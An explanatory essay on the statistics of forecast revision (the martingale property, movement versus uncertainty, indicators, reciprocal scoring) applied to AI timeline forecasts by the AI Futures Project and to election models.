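Suppose you give a milestone a 30 percent chance. You also think there is an 80 percent chance that a coming report will show fast progress, which would raise your forecast to 50 percent. These beliefs are inconsistent. The favorable report alone contributes 0.8 × 50, or 40 points, to the average of your future forecasts, so your present forecast should be at least 40 percent.

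Polls don't have this property. In the summer of 1988, Michael Dukakis had a large lead in the polls, but Gelman and colleagues argue that a well-informed forecaster in July should already have allowed for the expected shift toward George H. W. Bush. They admit that The Economist's 2020 forecast also lacked the property, because it used current economic conditions without allowing for how these might change by November. Allowing for such changes would have lowered the forecast's probability of a Biden victory early in the campaign.

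The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that, for a sound forecaster, the expected movement of a probability equals the expected fall in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. The uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty.

The proof for one revision is short. Call the new probability q. Since the average of q is p,

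average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²

The expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q). Because the average of q equals p, those two terms cancel, which leaves the same expression, the average of q² minus p². Adding up the revisions gives the result for a series.

Consider a forecast that goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.3 and then to 0.7:

| Revision | Squared movement | Fall in uncertainty |
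|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total | 0.29 | −0.05 |

This forecaster has changed position a lot and is now less certain than at the start. A perfectly sound forecaster could still produce this path, because the rule holds only on average. Suppose the first piece of news has a 40 percent chance of moving the forecast from 0.2 to 0.5, and otherwise moves it to zero. The second has a 71 percent chance of moving it from 0.5 to 0.3, and otherwise moves it to 1. The third has a 43 percent chance of moving it from 0.3 to 0.7, and otherwise moves it to zero. Each revision has the martingale property, and all three swings happen about 12 percent of the time. On average, the 60 percent of forecasts that drop straight to zero offset the excess movement in the others.

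It therefore takes many separate questions to show that a forecaster moves too much. Even then, the test can miss obvious faults. If a forecast rises from 20 to 80 percent in six equal steps, its movement is only 0.06 and its uncertainty is the same at the end as at the start, so it nearly passes, even though an observer could have guessed the direction of the later steps. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day until the outcome is known passes exactly, although those forecasts are useless.

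### Revisions of AI dates

The AI Futures Project's January 2026 account lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have arrived. AGI here means roughly TED-AI. The table shows some of these dates.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
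| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's first two medians are rough guesses based on the probabilities he gave for 2040, and the November 2020 figure refers to a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

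From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland revised the date five times, always to an earlier one. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16. Some of Lifland's reasons were clearly new evidence, such as surprisingly high scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The mid-2024 revision came partly from spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, which is weaker evidence because their views were already available.

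Both forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, but in April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved both medians for TED-AI earlier by about a year and a half. These revisions don't look like a steady drift in one direction, but two colleagues responding to the same news provide very little data.

Median dates are also a poor way to test the martingale property, because a median can move later even if the forecaster learns nothing surprising. Suppose someone thinks a milestone has a 13 percent chance of arriving each year, however long we have waited. The median is then always about five years away, so it moves one year later with each year that passes without the milestone. We see only delays because the milestone hasn't happened yet.

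It is better to follow the probability for one fixed date. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave human-level machine intelligence a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave it 40 percent. In November 2020 he put the chance of passing the point of no return by 2030 at about 50 percent, and in January 2026 he gave AGI the same chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If we treat these last two events as equivalent, his forecast for 2030 was about the same five years later, though it must have been higher in between, when his median was 2027.

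METR's report on Anthropic led to much larger revisions in November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. After the report, he and his coauthors expected one in 2027. Their model had given a speedup that large very little chance, so a big revision was reasonable if METR's estimate was right.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these revisions but argues that many people should have made them months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing, so a report from inside Anthropic should not have been so surprising. Tadepalli thinks people are now revising their forecasts too quickly. If Mowshowitz is right that people react slowly, their next revisions should tend to move the dates even earlier, whereas if Tadepalli is right, the next revisions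 should tend to move the dates later. It will be hard to tell who is right from a few months of revisions, because most forecasters will be reacting to the same events.

### Choosing early indicators

A question that resolves sooner can help judge a long-range forecast if rival methods give different probabilities for it. The best measure of this difference is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one method gave the actual result divided by the probability the other gave it.

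Suppose a "fast" and a "slow" timeline method seem equally likely to be right. The table compares three invented indicators that will resolve next year. We again measure uncertainty about which method is right by p(1 − p), and the last column shows the share of it that each indicator's result would remove on average.

| Indicator | Fast method's chance of yes | Slow method's chance of yes | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no | Uncertainty removed |
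|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.38 | 25% |
| B | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.5 | 1% |
| C | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 0.95 | 2% |

Indicator C would be strong evidence if it happened, but it probably won't happen under either method. Indicator A is much more useful.

Suppose the fast method gives a milestone a 60 percent chance by 2035 and the slow method gives it 10 percent. With even odds between the methods, the combined forecast is 35 percent. If A resolves yes, the odds become 3.5 to 1 in favor of the fast method, and the combined forecast rises to 49 percent. If A resolves no, the combined forecast falls to 24 percent. The average of those two results, weighted by their probabilities, is again 35 percent, as the martingale property requires.

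The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find good indicators with "conditional trees". Researchers begin with a distant question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and ask experts which earlier events would most change their answer. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each event and how likely the final outcome would be with and without it. Each event is a branching point, and further questions can follow whether or not it happens.

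*Conditional Trees*, a 2024 report from the Institute, describes interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters that produced 75 such questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers to some of these questions would change their forecasts. On average, the questions resolving by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. But the comparison was based on how much people expected to change their minds and did not test whether the questions predicted anything.

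Even a good indicator may do little to resolve a disagreement. In another 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Institute brought together people worried about AI and people skeptical of the danger. The two groups' estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions to narrow that gap by only about 1 point.

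METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic shows why it is hard to interpret an indicator after the fact. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the estimate rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would keep AI labor from speeding up research much. It doesn't rule out a shortage that starts to matter later, which Davidson considers more plausible.

Tadepalli objects that Anthropic may also have expanded its computing power for experiments faster than usual. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of that computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. If the added computing power could explain much of the faster progress, that progress is weaker evidence about AI's contribution. Forecasters could make the two explanations easier to separate by agreeing in advance to track both the pace of progress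 and the computing power used for experiments.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some questions may never resolve, or will resolve too late to reward anyone. Ezra Karger and coauthors proposed a way to score forecasts on such questions in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a group of skilled forecasters, and closer predictions score better. If you expect that group to be well informed and to try to be accurate, your best guess about their median should be close to your best guess about the truth.

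Karger and coauthors tested this method on questions with known answers. They rewarded some participants for accuracy and others for predicting skilled forecasters' answers. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than a control group without such rewards. Karger and coauthors also used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Those estimates can't be checked against later death counts, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't choose.

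The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people work as hard as ordinary scoring does, but much weaker evidence that their answers will be right on questions where the whole group is mistaken. The method rewards forecasters for sharing the group's errors and penalizes anyone who has good evidence that the others lack.

The 2022 tournament's question about AI reaching gold level at the mathematical olympiad shows how large this problem can be. If one forecaster had said 30 percent and another 3 percent, scoring them against the superforecasters' 2.3 percent would have given the first a squared error of 0.077 and the second almost none. Once AI reached gold level, their Brier scores would have been 0.49 and 0.94, so the forecaster with the worse reciprocal score would have been much closer to the truth.

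A poor reciprocal score could mean that a forecaster doesn't know the arguments that skilled forecasters find persuasive, or that the forecaster knows something they don't.

### Why forecasters may misstate their uncertainty

When nobody can check calibration, forecasters have reasons to sound more certain than they are. Most readers want to know who will win, and a forecaster who admits uncertainty may lose them to a more confident rival. A confident forecaster may also suffer little for being wrong. In 2016 the neuroscientist Sam Wang gave Hillary Clinton a 98 percent chance of winning, and the cartoonist Scott Adams gave almost the same chance to a Trump landslide. Neither happened, but as Gelman and colleagues point out, both men kept their audiences.

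Other incentives favor too much caution. If a forecaster's 50 percent intervals contain the result 70 percent of the time, readers will see mostly successes. Silver described 538's choices as "fairly conservative". In 538's published record, events given a 20 percent chance happened 14 percent of the time, and those given an 80 percent chance happened 88 percent of the time. Excessive caution would produce this pattern, though the record covers only a few elections.

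A forecaster's employer might also affect how wide the forecast's intervals are. In 2020, Silver's forecast at 538 had a 95 percent interval for Florida that was 32 points wide, measured by the margin between the candidates. In 2024, after leaving 538, he criticized its new model for a 35-point interval in Pennsylvania. Elliott Morris, who had produced narrower forecasts at The Economist, was running 538 by then. Gelman suggested that working at 538 might make a forecaster feel more responsible for what could go wrong, but he called this an offbeat hypothesis.

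Competition can lead forecasters to stay close to the consensus if they fear standing out, or to exaggerate what sets their forecast apart if they want to win a contest. News organizations also want something new to report every day. In The Economist's 2020 forecast, a half-point change in Biden's expected vote share would have moved his chance of winning by about 6 points, so a 1-point change in that chance was far too small to be meaningful.

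AI forecasters face some of the same pressures. A prediction that AI will transform the world next year will attract more attention than a prediction that it will do so in 2060, but it can embarrass the forecaster much sooner. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that its forecasters might unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, although Lifland had already seen the output of a simpler model.

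Publishing the code lets outsiders look for contradictions and mistakes, as titotal did with the April 2025 model, but it doesn't help them check whether an input set by judgment is true. Releasing simulated outcomes also helps, because readers can calculate conditional probabilities that the forecaster never intended to publish, such as Trump's chances of winning the election if he won California.

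Exact dates and full distributions make revisions easier to interpret. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 forecasters had delayed their predictions, but some compared the forecasters' original most likely year, 2027, with a later median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030, so measuring from 2027 made his delay look about a year longer than it was. Some reports also mistook results based on Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's forecast, because the project's website displayed Lifland's by default.
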